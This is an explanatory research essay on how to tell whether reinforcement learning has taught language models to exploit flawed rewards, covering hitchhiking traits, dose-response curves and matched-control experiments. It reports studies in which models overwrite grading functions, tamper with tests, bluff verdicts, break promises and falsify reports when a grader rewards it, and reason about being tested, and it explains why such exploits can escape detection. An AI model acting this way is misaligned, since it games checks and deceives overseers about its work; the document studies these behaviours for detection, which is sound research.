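A trait can grow even when neither the reward nor the fine-tuning examples single it out. Soubki and colleagues describe such hitchhiking with the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to track how a trait's average value changes between generations. In their version, the population is a model's possible answers, and each training update produces a new generation.

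Let g(y) be the trait score of answer y before an update and g′(y) its score afterwards. Let ω(y) be the factor by which the update multiplies the probability of that answer, so ω = 2 if the answer becomes twice as likely. The average of ω over the old policy's answers is 1, because the new probabilities must add up to one. The new average of the trait is the old policy's average of ω × g′, which gives

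change in the trait = average of (ω × g′) − average of g

Writing g′ as g plus its change separates this into two parts:

change in the trait = [average of (ω × g) − average of g] + average of (ω × (g′ − g))

Because ω averages 1, the part in square brackets is a covariance:

change in the trait = Cov(ω, g) + average of (ω × (g′ − g))

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the update favors answers with more of the trait. The other part, the transmission term, measures changes in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it.

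For example, suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and one update makes each flattering answer 10% more likely. The average of ω × g is then 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22, the covariance is 0.02, and the share of flattering answers rises to 22%. If the update follows the exponential formula, ω depends only on the reward, and the equation gives the idealized model's covariance result.

The Price equation has no term for the reward, and it holds for any update, including one driven by a random reward or by GRPO's length bias. It can therefore show that training favored answers with a trait, but not why. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a form of accounting and note that it can't forecast a training run without further assumptions.

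### Hitchhiking in a simulation and in a small model

The first experiment was a simulation in which everything could be calculated exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality, and better answers were more likely to earn reward. Some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward was the same in every setting.

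The effect can be large. Suppose the trait starts in 20% of answers and its underlying score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If training made the model always give the best of 16 answers, about half of its answers would have the trait, even though removing it would leave their reward unchanged.

In the arithmetic experiment with hints, Soubki and colleagues then looked for hitchhiking in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained it for 100 updates under each of six conditions, with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, or with no hints. They ran each condition three times. Although only correct answers earned reward, the model learned to defer to wrong hints in the conditions where the training hints were right at least half the time.

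To measure this, they gave each of 512 test questions two different wrong hints and recorded how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints, even if it is bad at arithmetic, and 1 for a model that always copies them. The Price equation's estimate of the total change, which uses only the covariances from each update, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

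Answers were limited to 16 tokens, which left the model almost no room to write out a calculation, so copying a fairly reliable hint earned more reward than guessing. Deference was therefore less incidental than the floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes. The flaw was in the choice of prompts, because deference lowered the reward on too few of them.

### Comparison traits that did stay flat

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues chose their comparison traits before training by measuring which traits were unrelated to the reward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features. They sampled answers from Qwen3.5-2B-Base to grade-school mathematics problems and picked the five features most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five that were almost uncorrelated.

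They then trained the model for 20 updates, changing only the layers after the one they measured, so that the features of any fixed answer couldn't change. The positively correlated features generally rose, and the negatively correlated ones generally fell. The uncorrelated features stayed close to their initial levels overall, although a few moved temporarily. Some traits can therefore serve as flat comparisons, but an investigator should choose them by measuring their correlation with the reward, not by assuming that intended or copied traits will stay flat. Even traits chosen this way may not stay flat in a longer run, because the correlations can change as the model does.

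Internal measures of a trait can also mislead because training can change the measurement even when the answers stay the same. When the team trained all the layers, one feature's average level fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates. Selection had raised it by about 0.10, but changes inside the model had lowered the feature's level on the same answers by about 0.15. An investigator who saw only the total would have wrongly concluded that training disfavored answers with the feature. Measuring traits in the text of the answers avoids this problem.

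### Do exploited traits rise faster or for longer?

A defender of the test could stop requiring comparison traits to stay flat and claim only that exploited traits rise faster or for longer. This is somewhat plausible, because cheating is often easier than doing the task, and a real skill stops improving when the model reaches the limit of its ability. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating spread quickly while the true reward fell. But an answer that cheats doesn't count as a solution to the puzzle, so once nearly every answer cheats, few honest solutions can remain. The experiment therefore can't show how fast cheating and honest solving would grow if they didn't compete.

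In the idealized model, there is no general reason for exploits to grow faster than other traits. On a given prompt, a yes/no trait's initial speed depends on its starting share and its reward gap, and gold reward affects neither. Copying also changes the speed. Khalifa and colleagues varied the proportion of cheating examples in fine-tuning sets of 2,000 while keeping the reward fixed. In three small models, cheating began later when these examples made up 5% of the set than when they made up 10% or 20%. A steep curve may therefore reflect what the model copied before reinforcement learning rather than a larger flaw in the reward.

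A longer rise is also not specific to exploits, since standard GRPO kept lengthening answers after reward gains had slowed. The sparse autoencoder experiment comes closest to measuring how long traits keep growing. The incidental traits, features correlated with reward, leveled off after three to five updates. The intended trait, the share of correct answers in training, kept improving, from about 16% in the first few batches to 63% in the last few. However, the run was short, and the features had no known connection to any exploit.

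None of these experiments compared the growth of exploited traits with that of other traits under matched conditions. A fair comparison would follow an exploited, an intended and an incidental trait through the same run, with equal starting shares and equal reward gaps. In the idealized model, all three would initially grow at the same rate, so any early difference would have to come from the way neural networks learn.

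### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out the curve that each explanation predicts. The gold reward column compares answers that differ only in the trait.

| Explanation | Trait level as the dose rises | Effect of more of the trait on gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited | Rises until nearly all answers have it or the reward gap closes | Negative |
| Intended and rewarded | Rises in the same way | Positive, unless the trait spreads to prompts where it does harm |
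| Intended but not in this reward | Flat if unrelated to the reward, otherwise rises or falls | Positive where developers wanted the trait |
| Imitated | Rises, falls or stays flat, depending on which copied pattern training settles on | Either direction, or none |
| Hitchhiker | Follows its correlation with what the reward favors | Often none, but negative on prompts where the correlation breaks down |
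| Side effect of the training algorithm | Can rise after reward gains have slowed, or under a random reward | Either direction, or none |

Gold reward separates exploited traits from intended ones, but a harmful incidental trait can match an exploited trait in both columns. To distinguish them, an investigator has to change the correlation and retrain. In the arithmetic experiment, lowering hint accuracy to 25% prevented the deference without changing the reward.

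## Exploits that show no gradual rise

The dose-response test can also miss an exploit. A behavior that the reward overvalues may be too common at the start of training for its rate to rise, or too rare for training to reinforce it. It may also become common only late in training, decline before it rises, or lose out to another behavior that the reward favors more. In each case, the curve can look flat or falling over the doses an investigator measures.

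### Traits already near their ceiling

A trait that nearly every answer has before optimization can't become much more common, which the p(1 − p) factor reflects. In GRPO, the model can't learn to prefer a trait from a group in which every answer has it. If half of a model's answers have the trait, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are made up entirely of such answers. If 99% of its answers have the trait, 92% of groups are. Soubki and colleagues also varied the trait's starting share in their simulation, and this changed the trait's curve.

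Plotting log odds recovers some of the lost signal but takes a lot of data. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is the same change in log odds as a rise from 20% to about 71%, but in a sample of 1,000 answers, the number without the trait falls only from about ten to one. It is easier to choose prompts on which the starting model shows the trait about half the time.

### Exploits the model never tries

Optimization can't select an exploit that the starting model never produces, and a very rare one may not appear often enough for training to reinforce it.

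The research group EleutherAI ran into this problem while trying to produce reward hacking on purpose. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Each kind had its own faulty checker, and a secure checker tested whether the program worked. The team trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty checker had missed.

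From these curves alone, an investigator might have concluded that the reward was sound, although the team had built flaws into it. The team then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's weak tendency to hack unprompted also explains the slow learning in the earlier runs. Asking a model directly to find exploits is therefore a simple way to check a flat curve.

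In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much experience a rare behavior needs. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, which let them set how common a behavior was before reinforcement learning. In the puzzles, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails by chance, and occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool works. After a normally reliable key fails twice, switching tools is more likely to work. Switching is legitimate, but GRPO would reinforce a rewarded exploit in the same way.

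When the puzzles showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When they showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and training reduced the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and half. With four to eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level, so a behavior that became less likely at one dose was usually learned at a larger one.

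The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt makes the switch and wins. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with 35, and a 90% chance with 80. The total number of attempts predicted this less well. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when attempts were in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did when they were in groups of 256.

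If an exploit appears in one of every 10,000 answers and always earns the reward, a run would need about 350,000 answers to produce 35 successful groups. That is nearly three times as many answers as in each run by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but well under 1% of the number in Reflection's commercial run. A small replication could easily show no rise in an exploit that the model learns in the full run. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and training settings, so this is only a rough estimate of the scale needed.

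More training doesn't produce every missing behavior. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates rare behaviors that reweighting can amplify from those that require new information, tools or learning processes. For example, a flat dose-response curve for a model without internet access is weak evidence of how the same model would behave once it can browse.

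### Exploits that appear late or suddenly

Researchers found abrupt exploits in simpler systems before they looked for them in language models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell sharply once capability passed some threshold.

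In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The developers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this. Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, so the thresholds they found are mostly in capability rather than the amount of training.

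In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found that hacking rose late in training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, using an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes as the proxy. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Hacking did not reach a sustained rate of 25% until about step 164, after which it climbed toward 65%. An investigator who stopped at step 100 would have seen true reward near its peak. The same recipe produced lower final hacking rates in smaller models, with 8% at 1.5 billion parameters and 48% at 7 billion.

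A behavior can rise late without an abrupt change in what drives it. Suppose that, in the idealized model, a trait starts in one of 10,000 answers and always adds one unit of reward. Its share reaches 1% at s = 4.6, 50% at s = 9.2 and 99% at s = 13.8. On an ordinary graph the share looks flat until about s = 4.6, but its log odds rise in a straight line throughout. An investigator can tell a steady rise from a true jump if there are enough answers at each dose to count rare cases.

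Other measurements may give an earlier warning. Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5% of the time but often gave clear, specific answers to all three questions. Twenty steps later, the average hacking rate was 37%.

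The response also depends on earlier training. At step 180, when the hacking rate was about 40%, the team switched a copy of the model to the complete tests, and hacking fell to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests. Hacking returned to a sustained 25% within 22 steps; it had taken 164 steps the first time. A model can therefore hack rarely after a final stage with a better reward and still relearn an old exploit quickly.

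### Curves that fall before they rise

A trait can become less common under weak optimization and more common under strong optimization, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers flatter the user. Of these, 98% are clumsy and earn a reward of 0, while 2% are skillful and earn 5. Every candid answer earns 1.

Flattering answers earn 0.1 on average, much less than candid ones, so a small dose reduces their share, from 50% to about 43% at s = 0.5. But the exponential formula multiplies the few high-scoring flattering answers much faster than the rest. By s = 0.5 they make up about a fifth of all flattering answers, which raises the average reward for flattery to 1, and flattery's share starts to rise. It reaches 59% at s = 1 and 98% at s = 2. An investigator who measured only s = 0 and s = 0.84 would find 50% both times and report no effect.

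Best-of-n makes the dip much deeper. Flattery falls from 50% at n = 1 to 7% at n = 6, because almost any candid answer scores higher than the clumsy flattery. It then rises to 28% at n = 32, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256. Researchers who stopped at n = 32 would conclude that the reward discourages flattery. A reversal like this may be one reason Sharma and colleagues found conflicting results on mimicry.

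Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed a similar pattern in real training. They let two small models modify the tests that graded their code. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often tried to tamper with the tests but mostly failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they went back to tampering and succeeded. The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. Unlike in the worked example, the models also changed their method of cheating, so reweighting a fixed set of answers can't fully explain the return to tampering.

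The models seem to have returned to tampering because they earned little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving honestly and never went back to tampering. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, tampering returned sooner in both models. The same grading flaw can therefore produce a falling curve on easy problems and a late rise on hard ones.

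### Rewards that also favor the opposite

A reward may favor both flattery and accuracy. Suppose flattery adds one unit and a correct answer adds two, but only 30% of flattering answers are correct, compared with 80% of candid ones. Flattering and candid answers then both earn an average reward of 1.6. If 20% of answers are flattering at first, that share is still only 21% at s = 0.5, but it rises to 25% at s = 1, 42% at s = 2 and 84% at s = 4. Stronger optimization makes nearly all answers of both kinds correct, so candid answers lose the accuracy advantage that had offset the reward for flattery.

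*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this kind of competition in reinforcement learning. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. The model receives a fixed reward, b, whenever it calls a program correct, whether or not it is. It receives r for calling a program buggy, but only if it supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always receives b. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, honesty gives a higher average reward when p × r is greater than b.

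Most of the experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure. When p × r was between 1.6 and 3 times b, the model gave the honest verdict at least 97% of the time at every evaluation. The bluffing curve looked flat, although every bluff earned a guaranteed reward. When p × r was 0.8 times b, the same starting model ended up bluffing almost every time. Rewarding bluffs was a flaw in both cases, but it showed in the curve only when honest work earned too little reward to compete.

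At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty first fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. Bottman and Oblomkov traced the dip to puzzles on which the unchecked verdict was the right answer. Learning to give that verdict on those puzzles also made it more common on puzzles where it was a bluff. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed nearly all of this movement.

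An investigator who controls training can look for a hidden incentive by reducing the reward for the competing trait. Someone who can only score answers can compare the scores of flattering and candid answers that are equally accurate.

### Toy models of training dynamics

Two simplified mathematical models suggest why such delays might occur, though neither is a measurement of language models. Geodesic extended its three-answer model to a case where the policy can fail a task, complete it honestly for an average reward of 0.8, or hack it for a reward of 1. If hacking is rare at the start, the policy learns the honest solution first and starts hacking only later. Geodesic credits Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, with a proof that exact updates in this model always eventually settle on the highest-reward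 answer. When the policy learns from small samples, chance in the first few steps can lead it to hack much earlier.

The delay is long because the updates favor answers that are already common. Let h be the share of answers that hack the reward. Once failures have disappeared, the log odds of hacking rise at a rate proportional to h(1 − h), so h rises at a rate proportional to h²(1 − h)². If h starts at 1%, it stays below 5% for about three quarters of the time it takes to reach 50%. If it starts at 0.1%, reaching 50% takes about nine times as long. The curve looks like a sudden jump, although the reward and the update rule never change.

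*Physics of RL* models the effect of variety in training tasks. It divides a language model's answers into those that involve reasoning about how to earn reward and those that don't. Such reasoning starts out rare, but it earns more on average and transfers well between tasks. The rarer it is at the start, the more kinds of task training must include before it takes over. This relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required number of tasks by about the same factor.

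The author calls several of the model's assumptions strong and unrealistic. One is that skill gained without reasoning about reward does not help when reasoning about reward. If the pattern holds in real models, a flat curve from training on a few kinds of task would not predict the result of training on many, even with the same number of steps.

### The doses a study needs

For best-of-n, the range of n should depend on how rare the exploit might be. If the exploit appears in 1% of answers, n must be about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, n should be at least roughly three divided by the exploit's starting share of answers, so a test that stops at n = 32 can easily miss exploits rarer than about one answer in ten. For reinforcement learning, the range should cover the number of answers, the variety of tasks and the model size of the run in question. A planted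 exploit of similar rarity is a useful check. If its rate also stays flat, the study can't rule out other exploits.

Doubling n with each dose is a sensible spacing, and in the 2% example it would reveal both the dip and the recovery by n = 128. Reinforcement learning needs closely spaced checkpoints. The retreat Wu and Tang observed lasted about 15 steps, so checkpoints saved every 50 steps would have missed it.

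Repeated runs also matter, because learning can be close to all or nothing. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested each of 210 runs on nine puzzle rules. In 138 runs the model didn't learn to switch for any rule, in 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in the other 19 it learned to switch for only some. If an exploit appears in half of all runs, a single run will miss it half the time, but five independent runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

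Each dose also needs enough answers. If a test finds no exploits in 1,000 answers, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 300,000 exploits in a run of 100 million answers. Detecting small changes in common traits requires even larger samples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap in inappropriate agreement of about one percentage point at step 250. Detecting a one-point rise from a rate near 38% with 80% reliability takes roughly 37,000 independent answers at each dose. A study that reports a flat curve should therefore state the largest dose it tested and the smallest rise it could have detected.

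## Experiments with a matched comparison

Experimenters can't identify the cause of a rising curve from that curve alone, but they often can by adding a second curve from a matched comparison. They have built such comparisons by closing a loophole in the grader and repeating the training, by giving copies of one model opposite beliefs about what earns reward, and by tracking traits that the suspected cause should not affect.

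### The same training without the loophole

In December 2025, researchers released a small coding environment with a deliberate flaw. They used it to train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A function called run_tests() graded each solution, but the model could define its own function with the same name, which replaced the real one. The prompt named the function but did not hint that the model could overwrite it.

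An answer counted as a hack only if it passed the model's own version of the function and failed the real tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every GRPO run, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models hacked in 79% of their answers on the evaluation problems. In another 14%, they replaced the function even though their solution was correct. Some replacements returned without checking anything, while others checked a few cases whose answers the model had written into its solution. The evaluation varied the function's name, so the models hadn't simply memorized it.

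The comparison runs trained models on the same problems with the loophole closed. The researchers then tested these models with the loophole open, and the models hacked in roughly 0% of answers. Testing each model only under its own training conditions would have guaranteed a difference, because the comparison models would have had no loophole to exploit.

The gap between the two groups, about 79 percentage points, estimates the effect of the loophole. Better programming skills, longer answers and quirks of GRPO can't explain the gap, because they would have affected both groups. The researchers ran each condition with three random seeds, so a single lucky run probably doesn't explain it either.

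The two groups match in training steps but not in reward gained, because a model that hacks will soon earn more than one that solves problems honestly. It is better to match steps here because the experimenter sets them, while the extra reward is partly a result of the hacking. Matching checkpoints by reward would pair an early checkpoint from one group with a late one from the other, mixing the effect of the loophole with the effect of training time.

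This kind of control identifies the part of training that a behavior depends on, but that part need not be a grading error. When Soubki and colleagues removed the hints from their arithmetic problems, deference to wrong hints also stayed near zero, although their grader had never made a mistake. The coding experiment supports the stronger conclusion because the real tests measure gold reward.

A learned reward that scores flattery too highly is harder to correct, because no single line of code contains the bias. Retraining the reward model on different comparisons may also change its other preferences. Sharma and colleagues made a "non-sycophantic" reward model by adding text to the conversation. This is closer to a matched control, but they used it only to select answers.

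### Reward-seeking and reward exploitation

The loophole experiment also leaves open whether the models learned one trick, redefining any function that looks like a grader, or a broader habit of working out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to measure the broader habit, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

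Reward exploitation depends on whether the proxy overvalues a trait, while reward-seeking depends on how the model chooses what to do. A model can exploit a reward without any concept of a grader, for example by always adding the command that skips a difficult test because that worked in training. Conversely, a reward-seeker with an accurate grader may do exactly what its developers want. A growing tendency to seek reward therefore doesn't prove that the reward was flawed, but it makes future flaws more dangerous because the model will change its behavior to suit them.

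Ordinary testing can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed accordingly.

### Implanting opposite beliefs

The researchers taught the model the grader's preference through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos, textbooks and similar texts that all present a false claim as fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize it as a test. For each claim, another language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model had no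 examples of that behavior to copy.

Implanting a single belief would give an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted comprehensions after reading that European law preferred them, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law.

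To remove this ambiguity, the team trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority prefers its opposite − rate of f when the preferences are reversed

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both rates would rise by similar amounts and the gap would stay close to zero.

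The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mostly reports the difference in log odds.

### The grader gap during o3's training

The team applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three features of coding style that have no right answer: whether a program uses comprehensions or loops, whether it uses single or double quotation marks, and whether it catches errors or stops when one occurs. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, a fictional European regulation. Each pairing of authorities needed its own fine-tuned copies, 36 per checkpoint in total.

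Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints against every opposing authority. The gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. For each opponent, the paper reports a probability of 1.000 that the average grader gap rose. This figure accounts for chance in the sampled answers but not for variation between training runs.

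The rise was large and nearly steady on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises in a realistic working environment and on coding tasks combined with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why. In those last two settings, the models may seek reward less strongly or recall the implanted facts less often.

The flat comparisons rule out a general drift toward whichever authority the documents mention. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, which would magnify any preference the model already had. The pairs without the grader could then look flat because their gaps started near zero, while an existing preference for the grader appeared to grow. The researchers tested this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints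 more chances to recall the documents, and found that neither adequately explained the results.

### When honesty depends on the grader

The same method can test more consequential behavior than the use of quotation marks. In one evaluation, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its coding task, so it has to either break the promise or fail the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped the two roles. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

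| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log odds. On a second task, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

These results also show why the comparison needs two copies. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets discussed honesty at length. An experimenter with only the first set would have concluded that learning about a grader that rewards finishing no matter what makes a model more honest.

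When the late checkpoint believed that honesty would be rewarded, its dishonesty rate was 9%, lower than the early checkpoint's rate in either condition. Someone who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model. A dose-response curve for dishonesty could therefore rise or fall over the same training run, depending on what the model believed about the grader.

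### Tests on models with known habits

Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on versions of Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The larger rise in gpt-oss-120b is consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned to reward hack more strongly.

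The documents never mentioned the models' exploits, so the larger gap suggests that the models had learned something broader than a set of tricks. But the experiment compared each cheating model with the original model, not with a copy trained for just as long on the same tasks with the tests secured. Reinforcement learning on coding might have increased reward-seeking even without cheating, and the o3 results make this quite plausible. Adding the control from the Qwen3-4B experiment would show how much of the rise from 33 to 86 points came from the cheating.

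The team also fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure correctly identified the authority each copy was trained to please. But on the other three evaluations, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and this copy had learned its role least well. This makes the size of a gap harder to interpret than its change between two checkpoints.

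The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning might also change more than the implanted belief, and the team did not check for this broadly on unrelated prompts. Future models might recognize the implanted beliefs and hide their real preferences. A flat result is especially hard to interpret because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

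In an independent test, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its RLVR stage and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may not have grown in that model, whose training differs from o3's, or the implanted beliefs may not have influenced its behavior enough to reveal the change.

### Reasoning about graders without much hacking

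Models sometimes write about their graders while reasoning, and these passages are more direct but less reliable evidence of the same change. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code. A model can reason this way and then ignore the grader, so metagaming doesn't imply reward-seeking.

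Metagaming increased during part of o3's capabilities training, in evaluations of both alignment and engineering skill. A narrower measure, how often the model said it was in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations but stayed at zero on the engineering ones. Over the same period, the observed rate of successful reward hacking in training remained very low.

In this run, reasoning about the grader increased with the dose, but observed exploitation was rare. An investigator who treated such reasoning as a sign of exploitation would have concluded that the reward had serious flaws, without finding the hacks those flaws should produce. However, the count would exclude any undetected hacks, so the low rate doesn't prove that the training environments were sound.

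The study includes two comparisons. The first checks whether later checkpoints mention graders more often simply because they write more. On the task about falsified reports, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed. The second changes the incentive. The researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In another version, a score below the threshold would block it. During training, reasoning about being in an evaluation increased only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform, so longer training did not make the model talk about tests more in every situation.

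### Unrelated traits as negative controls

When repeating a training run is too expensive, an investigator can track negative controls within the same run instead.

A control whose measured rate stays flat is useful only if that rate could have changed. The pairs without the grader in the o3 experiment meet this condition fairly well. The copy of gpt-oss-120b that learned to please OpenAI's leadership showed a clear gap between leadership and users, so the method can detect such a preference. For other traits, investigators can prompt a model to show the control trait and check that the measured rate rises.

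The control also has to be unrelated to the reward, and this can depend on how a test presents the task. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model hacked and cheated on graded tasks. On alignment tests with no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and still refused to help with a terrorist plot, so tests of this kind seem to be a good negative control. When the researchers added a prompt about grading and made a grader clearly visible, the model did things it had otherwise refused to do. An investigator would therefore have had a flat control with the first version of the tests and a rising one with the second.

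If a control trait moves, the investigator can estimate how much of the suspect trait's rise remains after allowing for the general change. Suppose flattery rises from 20% to 50% of answers while an unrelated trait rises from 20% to 30%. The odds of flattery have quadrupled, and the odds of the control trait have grown by a factor of 1.7. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 2.3, which would by itself raise flattery from 20% to about 37%. This correction assumes that the general change multiplied the odds of both traits equally, which is hard to verify with one control. The assumption is more credible if several controls move by similar factors, but if those factors vary widely, the correction is little better than a guess.

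Negative controls can't replace the run without a loophole, because a flat control doesn't rule out that the suspect trait is a hitchhiker.

### The variety of training as a further dose

These comparisons usually hold the training tasks fixed and vary the number of steps or the reward, but the range of tasks may matter just as much. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

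As a rough illustration, suppose a run makes 10,000 updates, divided equally among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 1,000 updates. With 100 kinds of task, that limit falls to 100. A general habit of working out what the grader checks could earn reward in all 10,000 updates in both cases. More variety therefore leaves the general habit with less competition from narrow tricks. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with its toy model.

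In a dose-response test, two checkpoints trained for the same number of steps, or even with equal divergence from their starting models, may have had very different doses of the pressure that produces reward-seeking. A matched experiment would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on 1, 10 and 100 kinds of task, and measure the grader gap in each copy.

Deleting the flawed tasks to create a control removes the loophole but also makes the training less varied, so a fall in reward-seeking could come from either change. Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the tasks and repairing their graders.

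### Who can run these comparisons

Outsiders with open weights and a modest budget can compare training with and without a loophole. Each run of the Qwen3-4B experiment took about three hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, so three runs with the loophole and three without would take about 72 chip-hours. Such an experiment shows what a loophole can do to a particular model. Tracing a released model's behavior to a flaw in its developer's reward requires the developer's training environments and graders, and usually its computers.

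The test with opposite beliefs requires an investigator to fine-tune weights from at least two points in training. Outsiders can get these weights for some open models, as vigji did for Olmo 3, and vigji has published the code, documents and fine-tuned weights. With only one released checkpoint, an investigator can measure a grader gap but can't tell whether training increased it. The o3 results depended on checkpoints that OpenAI had not released.

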